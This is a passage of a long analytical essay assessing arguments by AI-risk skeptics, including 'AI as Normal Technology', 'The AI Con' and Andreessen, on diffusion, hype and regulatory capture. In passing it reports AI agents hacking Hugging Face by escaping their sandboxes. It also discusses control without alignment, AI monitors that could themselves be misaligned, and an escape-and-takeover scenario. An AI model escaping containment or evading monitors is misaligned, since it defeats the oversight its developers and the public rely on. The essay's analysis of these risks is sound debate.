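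Even the weak claim is open to dispute, because it assumes that risks arise only at deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face from sandboxes that should have contained them. If that counts as deployment, the word covers almost any time someone runs a model, and there are fewer chances to intervene than the guide suggests.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, comes close to making the charge. Its author complains that Narayanan and Kapoor deny understating AI's impact but then make arguments that do understate it, and that they profess only to state a worldview but go on to defend propositions. The second complaint is partly fair. Narayanan and Kapoor do say in a note that their essay's goal is to state a worldview "rather than defending a proposition", and "policymakers should reject nonproliferation" is a proposition. However, the note's purpose is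 to explain why they don't answer every counterargument, and the essay's policy recommendations are obvious to anyone who reads it to the end.

The defence is that Narayanan and Kapoor hide none of this. They say in the introduction that they consider superintelligence incoherent and that drastic measures against it would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, and they argue for both claims at length. In the guide they say that they don't mean "nothing to see here, move along", and that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, except that it wouldn't have signalled their disagreement with people who think AI is exceptional. They also tell readers not to take them for AI skeptics because of the title, and point out that their expectations for AI's effect on work are towards the aggressive end of the range among economists who study it.

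Narayanan and Kapoor's best defence is a remark in the guide that readers can coherently accept the essay's economic case and reject its safety case, or the reverse, because the two overlap so little. The economic case is that better AI won't remove the barriers to diffusion, and the safety case is that people can control AI without aligning it. The remark counts against the charge because a motte-and-bailey depends on readers carrying their agreement over from the easy claim to the hard one.

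### Does slow diffusion make catastrophe less likely?

They are right to separate the two arguments, because slow diffusion is much less reassuring about catastrophe than about jobs. A technology changes the economy when a large share of firms use it well. Suppose 1% of 10,000 laboratories adopt a new tool in its first year. Those 100 laboratories will hardly affect the economy, but one of them may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

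How much slow diffusion helps depends on how the catastrophe would happen.

| Route to catastrophe | Does slow diffusion help? | What the essay relies on besides |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system fails while running something critical, such as a power grid | Yes, because cautious operators wait | Regulation, and the cost of accidents to the firms that cause them |
| Someone uses AI to attack computers or make a pathogen | Hardly, because one user is enough | Better defences, such as screening orders for dangerous materials |
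| A misaligned system escapes its developer's control | Only if it first needs people to give it wide access | Monitoring, restricted access and tests for deception |
| Rival armed forces rush to deploy AI | Unclear | Nothing, since the essay leaves out military AI |

The journalist Derek Thompson raised this problem in 2026, accepting the argument about jobs but not the one about safety. He argued that AI's dangers emerge in ways that even its developers don't foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They conceded that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, but said that their case about misuse rests instead on the balance between attackers and defenders.

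Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is software that hunts for security flaws. Such programs have been better than any unaided person for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. The transition was rough, though. Kapoor and Narayanan recall a time when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

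An attacker can use a flaw as soon as they find it, but a defender benefits only once someone fixes it. Kapoor and Narayanan call Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find flaws so that others can fix them, important but insufficient. They also want AI-assisted security testing for schools, small businesses and others that can't yet defend themselves, and rewards for experts who report flaws beyond those in tech companies' products.

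For defense against biological attacks, "AI as Normal Technology" relies on the steps that come after an attacker obtains information. The attacker still needs materials, equipment and skills that people learn only by practice, and governments can make each of these harder to get.

Much of the 2026 essay is about the downsides of restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated the harm, burdens people who didn't cause it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They recall that the American government once treated encryption software as an export-controlled weapon and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. Encryption later made online banking possible. They also argue that restricting the best models would gain a few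 months at most, because models that anyone can download are only a few months behind.

This last argument is about which policies work. Someone who accepts that no government can keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands could become more frightened as a result. The alternative that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend also depends on governments that they describe as bad at normal policymaking. They write that policymakers can either invest heavily in resilience now or be forced into harsher and less effective measures later. Their calm depends on that investment, which by their own account nobody has yet made.

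### The AI Futures Project's objections

The longest reply to the 2025 essay came that summer from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had published *AI 2027* two weeks before the essay appeared. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, improves rapidly and becomes superintelligent. The reply, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, whose writers include Scott Alexander, disputes six of the essay's theses:

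1. Advanced AI will be slow to diffuse.
2. Strict speed limits constrain AI progress.
3. Superintelligence is either meaningless or impossible.
4. Control is enough to make AI safe, without alignment.
5. Policymakers can put "speculative" risks in a separate category and give them less priority.
6. People need not prepare yet for risks that are far off.

The reply never uses the term "motte and bailey" and doesn't accuse Narayanan and Kapoor of evasion. It calls them "75% allies".

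The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying a sepsis tool, when the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads. It adds that professionals adopt AI without asking their institutions, citing one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer with an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two figures for doctors are so far apart that the studies must have used different questions or sampled different doctors, and neither is much evidence of how heavily a doctor relies on the answer.

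For catastrophic risk, the more important part of this objection is that only a few users matter. In *AI 2027*, these users are the AI laboratories, the government and the armed forces. Laboratories are skilled at using AI, face little regulation and can immediately use a new model to help develop the next one. Hospitals' caution does not slow this work. The essay's evidence about diffusion is almost irrelevant to laboratories and explicitly excludes the armed forces.

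Critics of "AI as normal technology" answer the claim that superintelligence is incoherent with a satirical argument from an earlier paper, which used the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is plainly larger than a human, even though size isn't a single scale either, and a snake may be longer than a person but thinner. This is a good answer to the point about scales, but Narayanan and Kapoor can fall back on their restatement of the fear in terms of capability and power, which doesn't need a scale of intelligence.

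That makes the dispute over control more important. The essay compares defence against misaligned AI to defence against phishing, the fake emails that trick people into giving up passwords, where most of the protection comes from filters and careful design. The AI Futures Project replies that such measures work against ordinary criminals but not against Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Spy agencies have good computer security and still worry that their own staff may be working for the enemy. If AI becomes as capable as a hostile state, developers will have the same worry about the systems they use as guards. The analogy applies only if AI becomes that capable, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. But they do propose using some AI systems to watch others, which fails if the watchers are misaligned too.

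Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if its true level may be zero and research could settle whether it is. An example is the asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. It was either on course or not, and better measurements would show which. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from events that haven't happened yet. They classify catastrophic misalignment as speculative.

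The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction. It replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, and that a fact nobody yet knows, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, could be decisive there too. The group also repeats Alexander's comparison with the early weeks of Covid.

The asteroid is an odd example to use in arguing for less attention to speculative risks, since astronomers responded to the 2% by watching it closely. The essay also recommends more research on AI risks, so it isn't as dismissive as this objection suggests. The AI Futures Project admits that it inferred the advice to look away, because Narayanan and Kapoor make "no explicit recommendations" there. They do write that if AI is normal technology, harms such as inequality and the erosion of democracy become "far more important" than the catastrophic ones, but that ranking depends heavily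 on the "if", because people fear catastrophe in case AI isn't normal.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the response mostly did not address their position, and declined to answer it point by point. They gave two main examples of this. Alexander treats AI's ability to improve itself as the central question, whereas they think that even self-improving AI would face external obstacles, such as the need to learn from the real world. Alexander had also argued that there was no reason for evolution on the savannah to have brought human forecasting to its highest possible level. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never thought of human ability as biological, since it depends on training and tools.

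The second example supports their complaint. The first is a real disagreement, and they partly concede the point in a footnote, where they say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They did not reply directly to the objections about control and speculative risk.

### The joint statement

In November 2025, the two sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, listing what they agreed on. Participants in a workshop that July had spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

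All the signatories agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that things will not be normal at all if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor would then consider their view to have failed or to be no longer useful. They don't expect strong AGI that soon, and think people will still outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

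The statement also says that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems will remain misaligned in ways that tests often miss, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. The signatories would not let current AI control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They all consider it dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, for a company to improve AI rapidly in secret. These positions strongly suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as unusual.

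### Forecasting and persuasion

Two of the 2025 essay's predictions can be checked sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the best humans are already near the limit in many tasks, because what remains is "irreducible error", the unpredictability due to chance. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if they work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

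The forecasting prediction is close to a decisive test. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, summer 2026), Scott Alexander judged the best AI and human forecasters too close to tell apart. Humans took the first two places in the spring Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament of about fifty questions, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Preseen's system beat every human in a separate contest on finance.

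Alexander also estimated scores on a scale that the forecasting site Metaculus uses to compare humans with AI. He put the best AI systems, with software that guides them through their research, at around 31 and top professionals at 36, with AI gaining about 0.9 points a month. At that rate AI would catch up in five or six months, around the start of 2027, and be more than five points ahead by that summer. The prediction fails only if AI outperforms people rather than just matching them, so it had not failed yet, but it would soon if the trend continued. Alexander, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, wrote that he had never found a decisive refutation of this prediction and called it a great test case. If AI levels off near the best humans, that will support Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view of human ability.

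People may still argue about the result, since the authors didn't say how large a lead would be "meaningful". In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top*, Alexander points out that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams equal, which makes matches hard to predict. On questions like that, even a brilliant forecaster can have only a slight edge.

A more serious difficulty is which tools the humans may use. The essay allowed them "simple automated tools". In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that advances in AI may improve both sides of the comparison, because human ability includes mastery of tools, including AI. If the human team may consult the AI forecaster, it can never fall far behind, because it can copy the answer. The prediction would then be almost certain to hold, but uninformative. The essay notes that in chess a human working with an AI can hardly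 do better than defer to it. Someone who can only defer to a machine doesn't control it in any sense that should reassure people.

The persuasion prediction looks weaker than it did, though nobody has refuted it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than skilled people who had strong incentives to win. This is evidence against the idea that the best human persuaders are near the limit. But the prediction covers only persuasion that requires a sacrifice from the listener. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised an earlier study in which participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, or at most give up a £20 bonus to charity. To refute the prediction, a study would have to show AI beating trained people at getting others to do themselves real harm, and an ethics board is unlikely to approve the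 most direct version.

### What readers made of "normal"

Most people encounter the phrase without reading the essay. A course page at Aalborg University in Denmark summarizes the essay as claiming that existing institutions are sufficient to keep humans in control, and concludes that if AI is normal, Denmark can rely more on adapting existing rules. The course assigns only the first and last of the essay's four parts, which cover why AI will spread slowly and what governments should do. It leaves out the arguments about superintelligence, control and misalignment in the middle two parts, which supply most of the premises connecting the modest thesis to the policy.

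The technology publisher O'Reilly introduced an interview about the essay by asking whether the notion that AI is "somehow unprecedented" might be wrong, and praised the essay for cutting through "the fog of hype". This fairly summarizes what Narayanan and Kapoor oppose, but a reader could easily take it to mean that nothing unusual is happening. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) was more precise, saying that they challenge the notion of AI as an existential threat. The center took this strong thesis directly from the essay rather than inferring it from the title.

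Others felt that the word "normal" didn't fit. Zuckerman was "deeply sympathetic" to the argument but worried by the word. Narayanan had described in an interview a future in which chief executives might leave most of their big decisions to AI, and a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* how the label could suit that future.

In a June 2026 review of Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell, an online journal in which academics recommend legal scholarship, the legal scholar Paul Ohm praised the phrase "AI as normal technology". He predicted that it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". People will ask how anyone can call generative AI normal, and will then learn that the word is a contrast with more extravagant claims. Ohm also called the phrase a "rhetorical shrink ray" that shrinks those claims, and valued it for putting the burden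 of proof on people who think AI is unlike anything before it. These effects would make a critic suspicious, because a slogan can shift the burden of proof in a reader's mind without giving any reason to think the danger is small. But this is one admirer's account of how the phrase works, and it doesn't show that Narayanan and Kapoor chose it for that effect.

Ohm's review also misinterprets the essay's advice about when to plan further ahead. The essay says that people will be better able to prepare for what comes next "if and when the scenario we describe in Part II materializes". Part II describes a world with advanced AI that is not superintelligent, but Ohm's quotation replaces the reference to Part II with bracketed words about AI models achieving superintelligence. The essay advises waiting for an intermediate stage before planning further ahead. Ohm's version has it advise waiting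 until superintelligence has arrived, which is much harder to defend.

### The five conditions

Narayanan and Kapoor assert, openly and often, that catastrophic risk calls for no extraordinary measures. They have not said that it calls for no special concern. They call the risk of bioweapons real, and they wrote in 2026 that AI's effect on computer security won't be smooth by default. A motte-and-bailey charge against them has to word the strong thesis as the first claim, because otherwise the critic is attributing to them a bailey they have not asserted.

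Even this version doesn't follow from the modest thesis. AI could take forty years to change the average office, and one attacker could still use it to cause a disaster in the second year, as Kapoor and Narayanan now say themselves.

The charge fails on the bridging premise, because "AI as Normal Technology" offers several. It argues that people can keep capable systems from gaining power, that defenders can benefit more than attackers, and that restrictions on who may have AI would be unenforceable and would make society more fragile. Some of these premises may be false, and the first looks weaker after Hugging Face. But they are clear enough that the AI Futures Project has attacked several of them at length.

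The best candidate for a retreat is the guide's "very weak claim". But Kapoor and Narayanan made that remark to readers who were looking for a hidden meaning in the word "normal", and in the same guide they repeated that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible and that control isn't hard. Thompson's challenge is a better test, because Thompson had already granted the modest thesis and was disputing only the strong one. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that slow diffusion doesn't protect anyone from an attacker and defended the strong thesis on other grounds, when they could have answered that AI spreads slowly.

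They never abandoned the strong thesis, so they can't have returned to it. The charge could still become justified later. If strong AGI arrived in the early 2030s and they replied that they had only ever claimed that a long chain of causes connects AI to its effects, they would be retreating, and a critic could quote the joint statement to prove it.

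## From "companies profit from alarm" to "the risk is hype"

AI companies often warn that their own products could be dangerous, and some skeptics answer that the warnings are advertising, because they make the products sound powerful. This answer can contain three claims:

1. AI companies gain when people believe that AI is powerful and dangerous.
2. Their warnings are therefore weak evidence that it is dangerous.
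3. The danger is therefore unreal, or not worth studying.

The word "hype" can mean either promotion or an unfounded claim, so it is easy to slide from talking about profit to denying the danger.

### What a motive can show

Suppose a roofer knocks on your door and says that your roof is about to leak. The roofer wants the work, so it is sensible to give the warning little weight. But concluding that the roof is sound would be a mistake, because the roofer would have said the same about a bad one. This is the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim as false because of where it came from. Giving a claim less weight because of its source is not a fallacy if the source would have made the claim whether or not it was true.

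Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that AI is catastrophically dangerous. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not AI is dangerous, the warning isn't evidence either way, and your estimate should stay at 5%.

Now suppose that researchers with nothing to gain report a finding that they would get in 60% of the dangerous worlds and 20% of the safe ones. They would report it in 30 dangerous worlds and 190 safe ones, so the chance that you live in a dangerous world is now 30 in 220, or about 13.6%.

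Most real warnings fall between these two cases. If a company would always warn when the danger is real, and would also warn 80% of the time when it isn't, its warning should raise a 5% estimate of the danger to about 6.2%. A motive to exaggerate weakens a warning as evidence but seldom makes it worthless.

A company's warning is evidence against the danger only if the company is more likely to give it when there is no danger. This could be the case, since tobacco companies played down a real danger. If AI companies would hide a real danger half the time but always advertise an imaginary one, you would hear the warning in 25 of the 50 dangerous worlds and all 950 safe ones, and your estimate should fall from 5% to about 2.6%. A skeptic who argues this way needs evidence that AI companies hide the dangers they believe in. Even then, a 2.6% chance of catastrophe is high enough to be worth studying.

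### *The AI Con*

Bender and Hanna make all three claims in *The AI Con* (2025), as they did in their 2023 article. They begin with a forum in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will bring catastrophe. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna write that such estimates come from fantasy, not data, and that talk of p(doom) is "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios" while companies do harm every day. They also describe what the companies gain, noting that venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning in the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of everything they invested that quarter.

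Bender and Hanna think the scenarios are imaginary for reasons other than company profits, and they mention profit to explain why people keep repeating them. This resembles the genetic fallacy but isn't an example of it. It is fair to explain why newspapers print horoscopes once someone has shown that horoscopes don't predict anything, and the same order of argument is legitimate here. But the explanation isn't evidence that the scenarios are imaginary, so that claim depends on their other reasons.

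One reason to distrust estimates of AI risk is the lack of data. When the guesses in a single room range from 0 to 90%, it's hard to believe that anyone there has measured anything. But that is as much a reason to distrust the people who said 0% as the people who said 90%.

Another reason is that they see "AI" as a marketing term that doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. They prefer to talk about automation, and they sort what companies sell as AI into five kinds: systems that make decisions (such as setting bail), classify things (such as faces), recommend products or films, transcribe or translate, and generate text and images. They argue that lumping these together makes each seem more intelligent than it is.

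Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the phrase to a grant proposal by the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. They needed a name that would cover an assortment of problems, appeal to a funder and set their work apart from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field. Bender argues that the phrase still sells things by grouping different problems under one name. A single technology that folds proteins, plays chess and holds conversations sounds as if it can learn anything, when in fact people built a separate system for each purpose.

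This is a useful warning against one kind of confusion, since the success of a protein-folding program is no evidence about chatbots. But an incoherent category can still contain something deadly. The word "chemicals" covers both table salt and nerve gas, and its breadth doesn't make nerve gas any safer. A person who fears catastrophe can also follow Bender and Hanna's advice and describe exactly what companies are automating, without using the word "AI". For example, they might fear that companies are automating the discovery of security flaws, and that people may lose control of the software that does it. Bender's point about separate systems has also become weaker, because a single language model can now translate, write software and look for flaws in it.

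Bender's best argument is that people understand language by imagining what its author must have meant, so fluent text makes them imagine a mind whether or not there is one. Her example is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in the 1960s. It used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions, much as some psychotherapists do. Weizenbaum was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

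This argument has the same form as the one about the company that would warn in all 1,000 worlds. If a chatbot would seem to have a mind whether or not it had one, the impression isn't evidence that it does. Someone who fears AI because of how chatbots talk should be less afraid after reading Bender. But the argument gives no reason to be less afraid of what AI systems do. People could see that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without imagining a mind behind them.

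Bender also cites work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that traces the pursuit of artificial general intelligence back to twentieth-century eugenics. This claim is about ideological origins rather than profit, but it has the same limits. If the history is right, it may be a reason to distrust some builders' aims, but it doesn't show what their systems will be able to do. In the article, Bender uses the history to describe AI as an ideology and never argues directly about extinction, but does conclude that no technology sold as AI lives up to the "fantastical" claims about what AI is or soon will be.

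A critic who accused *The AI Con* of a motte-and-bailey could easily find the strong thesis. The jacket asks whether AI is going to take over the world and answers "no". Jacket copy is the publisher's work, but Bender and Hanna wrote the text about imaginary scenarios. But they also give reasons for the strong thesis that have nothing to do with money. Those reasons are weak, but a critic can attack them, and I can't find a point in the book where they give up the strong thesis and defend only the claim about profit.

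The science journalist John Horgan heard Bender speak at the Stevens Institute of Technology in April 2026. Horgan (2026), in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, summarises part of Bender's case as "doomerism is hype, too". Horgan himself compares AI moguls to mobsters running a protection racket, because they promise to protect people from a threat that they create. The comparison works badly for anyone who thinks the threat is hype, because a protection racket makes money only if the mobsters really might burn down the shop.

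### Critics who repeat the advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, to describe criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. A company claims that its product will transform society, and a critic accepts the claim without checking it and warns that the transformation will be terrible. Both then spread the same exaggerated idea of the product. One of Vinsel's targets was *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary in which former technology workers warn about social media's power to control people's behaviour.

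Vinsel makes a good complaint about evidence. A critic who takes every fact from a press release can't provide better evidence than the press release. The company would have warned in all 1,000 worlds, so the chance of danger is still 5% even if a hundred columnists repeat its warning.

But calling a warning criti-hype doesn't show that it is false. To apply the word fairly, a skeptic has to find out where the critic's claims about the technology came from, and must also check whether those claims are true before calling the danger unreal. Vinsel was complaining about people who skip this kind of checking, so a skeptic who uses the word as a refutation makes a similar mistake.

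A skeptic can also leave motives out altogether. The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio compares attending AI risk conferences to going to a service of someone else's religion. Yet *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) says the conferences are "not full of cynics and frauds" but of well-meaning experts. Salvaggio thinks these experts have been misled by flimsy evidence, relying on faith in scaling laws and on personal anecdotes, and mistaking better-presented language for better reasoning. Salvaggio also thinks their belief is dangerous, because people who expect superintelligence within ten years may trust today's brittle systems with jobs they can't do.

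Salvaggio argues from evidence, so new evidence can count for or against the argument, and some has since counted against it. Scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have risen, and better presentation can't explain the rise because each answer is either right or wrong. This doesn't refute the worry about misplaced trust, which someone who fears catastrophe could easily share.

### Warnings as a way to capture regulation

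In another version of the argument, AI companies raise alarm more to frighten lawmakers than to excite investors. The alleged aim is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. A large AI company would persuade lawmakers that advanced AI is dangerous, and they would then require licences and expensive tests. The large company could afford these, but start-ups and people who give their models away might not, so the company would have fewer competitors.

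Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups, made this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's idea of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported Prohibition in America because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers profited from it because it removed their legal competitors. Andreessen thinks AI has sincere Baptists too, but that its bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from competition. He adds that some of the Baptists also make their living from worrying about AI.

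The analogy is fair about who gains from a law, but it also shows why that gain is irrelevant to the danger. Alcohol damaged people's livers in the 1920s regardless of how much money bootleggers made.

The record is mixed on whether AI companies have behaved like bootleggers. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models, as the capture argument predicts. But the next month TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* reported that the company had been asking European officials for weaker rules. In 2024 OpenAI opposed the California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed. That bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most of its burden would have fallen on OpenAI and a few other large companies. A company would have had little reason to support the bill if it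 wanted to use safety law against small competitors, but good reason if it thought its own warnings were urgent.

Anthropic asked for changes to the same bill, got some of them, and then told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought it was weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

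This looks more like a company that wants light rules and a hand in writing them than one trying to keep start-ups out. Both aims are self-interested, but alarm helps a company that wants rules to keep competitors out and is mostly a nuisance to one that wants light rules, because frightened voters ask for heavy ones.

### Marc Andreessen's case against the risk itself

Andreessen doesn't rely on the bootleggers when he argues that the danger is unreal. In a 2026 revision of their study, Koçak and colleagues reconstructed his argument from an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast and set it beside Eliezer Yudkowsky's. The language models they used supplied the reconstruction's wording and several premises that Andreessen left implicit.

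On this reconstruction, Andreessen argues that the case for existential risk is closer to religion than to science because it offers no testable hypothesis or falsifiable prediction. He adds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and the models supply the premise that the destruction of humanity is such a claim. He also argues that the case contradicts itself, because it involves a system clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug in its code or a rule it follows blindly could send it off course. He concludes that the case is unfounded speculation and not a legitimate scientific concern.

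Andreessen states the strong thesis openly here, and none of his premises is about anyone's income. A critic therefore can't fairly accuse him of committing the genetic fallacy in this argument or of hiding a bold claim behind a modest one, and has to answer the argument itself.

Yudkowsky's argument answers some of this. He says that developers train AI on computers connected to the internet, and that a capable enough system could escape through security flaws, then improve itself unobserved until it could kill everyone. The early steps are testable, and the Hugging Face hack, which came after the interview, roughly fits them, although LeCun blames the sandboxes. The last step can't be tested, because nobody would survive to report a positive result. Andreessen is right that this is a problem for the argument, but his own side has a similar problem, since no experiment today can show that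 a future system will be safe.

There is no contradiction, because a system can pursue a goal well whether or not the goal is a good one. A chess program can beat every human alive without any assessment of whether winning at chess is worthwhile. If its programmers had accidentally told it to lose, its skill would not correct the mistake. The fear is that a system with far broader skills would likewise pursue the goal it was given, even if its makers meant something else.

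The demand for extraordinary proof depends on how surprising the claim is, and people disagree about that from the start. The claim is extraordinary to someone who thinks of AI as another kind of software, but not to someone who thinks of it as a second intelligent species. Koçak and colleagues similarly trace the disagreement to two questions, whether the arguments have testable content and whether they contradict themselves. They treat the dispute over what an escaped system would do as a consequence.

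Other opponents of regulation put the strong thesis more angrily. *Progressive “Groups”, AI, and Diminishing Returns*, a post on the blog From the New World written after the 2024 American election, calls the movement concerned with existential safety "entirely unscientific". It also accuses people at several foundations of lying, saying they promised not to fund restrictions on research and then did. If that is true, it's a reason to distrust what those people say about their grants. The post argues separately about the science, saying that making models bigger was bringing diminishing returns and that believers answered this evidence with hypothetical questions about self-improving machines. That was a reasonable objection to anyone who expected catastrophe from scale alone, but it doesn't cover progress from better methods, which the post itself says researchers should be looking for.

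### Evidence about motives

If alarm were mainly a sales technique, we would expect people in the industry to sound more alarmed than people outside it. In their first analysis of the podcast data, which covered 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, Koçak and colleagues found that technology executives were less likely than academics to be pessimistic, though the difference was only marginally significant. Their larger revised analysis also found less pessimism among speakers from industry. Podcast guests are an odd sample, and many of the conclusions were about jobs or privacy, not extinction. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry is the main source of the fear.

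Companies can also profit from calm. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, expressing skepticism about "speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" about AI. Meta was giving its models away at the time, and limits on who could have powerful AI would have threatened that practice. Andreessen's investments give him a similar interest. To be consistent, a skeptic who discounts Altman's warnings because OpenAI might gain from them should also discount Clegg's and Andreessen's reassurances.

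Many warnings come from people with no AI company to promote. In 1960, decades before anyone could invest in a chatbot company, Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* that if people start a machine they can't easily interfere with, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio have spent most of their careers in universities. Geoffrey Hinton's case is more complicated, because Google paid $44 million for the company he had founded with two students, as Bender and Hanna recall, but he left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Academics have interests too, since alarming research can attract grants and publicity, but they don't gain much from making OpenAI's products look powerful.

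Some of the evidence comes from governments. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, since the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. But an earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded, so the test could have given a reassuring result. The result is therefore more like the independent finding in the example than the company's warning, though nobody knows whether it is really three times as likely if AI is catastrophically dangerous as if it isn't.

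A company's warning is better evidence if the company also gives something up in a way that makes sense only if it believes the warning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and would hold back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters were better. He said no incident had prompted the delay. A company that only wanted to look dangerous could have published a frightening essay and kept training.

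*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. This forecast measures how much the delay helps the world, not how much it costs Anthropic, so it doesn't prove, as a skeptic might claim, that Anthropic gave up little. A six-week delay could be expensive for a company in a close race and still make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives, since competitors keep working and Anthropic's own smaller-scale research continues. To judge Anthropic's sincerity, one would need to know how much money and competitive advantage it expected to lose, and how much it expected to gain from a reputation for caution before selling shares to the public.

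If the delay was expensive and Anthropic is entirely sincere, its warning deserves more weight than the roofer's, especially since its staff have seen models that outsiders haven't. But sincere people can be wrong about their own inventions, so outsiders would still need to see the evidence that frightened the staff.

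## When different people make the modest claim and the strong claim

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun both think that language models are too limited to lead to humanlike intelligence on their own. LeCun isn't worried at all about AI wiping out humanity, while Marcus wants governments to start work on a global treaty now, in case dangerous AI comes sooner than he expects. A critic who quoted LeCun on extinction and Marcus on the limits would be wrong to conclude that skeptics retreat from a bold claim to a modest one, because neither man would have done so.

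Social media makes this mistake easy. One person posts that AI takeover is a fantasy, a critic objects, and somebody else replies that chatbots still make things up. To the critic, "they" seem to have retreated to the modest claim, but the first person never replied and the second never made the strong claim. Anyone who accuses a group of a motte-and-bailey when different people made the two claims has to show what ties those people together.

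### Shackel's answer

People were already arguing in 2014 that if one person advances the bailey and another defends the motte, it is unfair to accuse either. Shackel agreed that this would be a good defence against a charge of fallacy, which needs a single argument. But he thought critics could still fault people who profess the same doctrine, because some believers advance its bold claims "under the cover provided by others who defend the Motte".

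A political party shows why this is reasonable. Suppose one candidate tells rallies that the party will abolish income tax, and another assures economists that it will only cut the rate slightly. Each candidate may be consistent, but they stand on the same manifesto and the party wins votes from both promises, so it is fair to ask the party which one it means.

The candidates chose to join their party, whereas a critic may have grouped two skeptics without asking either. Shackel permits the charge against a group only when its members declare their adherence to the doctrine, and he doesn't work through an example in which some adherents make the modest claim and others make the strong one. In his 2005 paper, he argued that Foucault, Rorty and others each included a position to retreat to in their own work.

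### "Fake and sucks"

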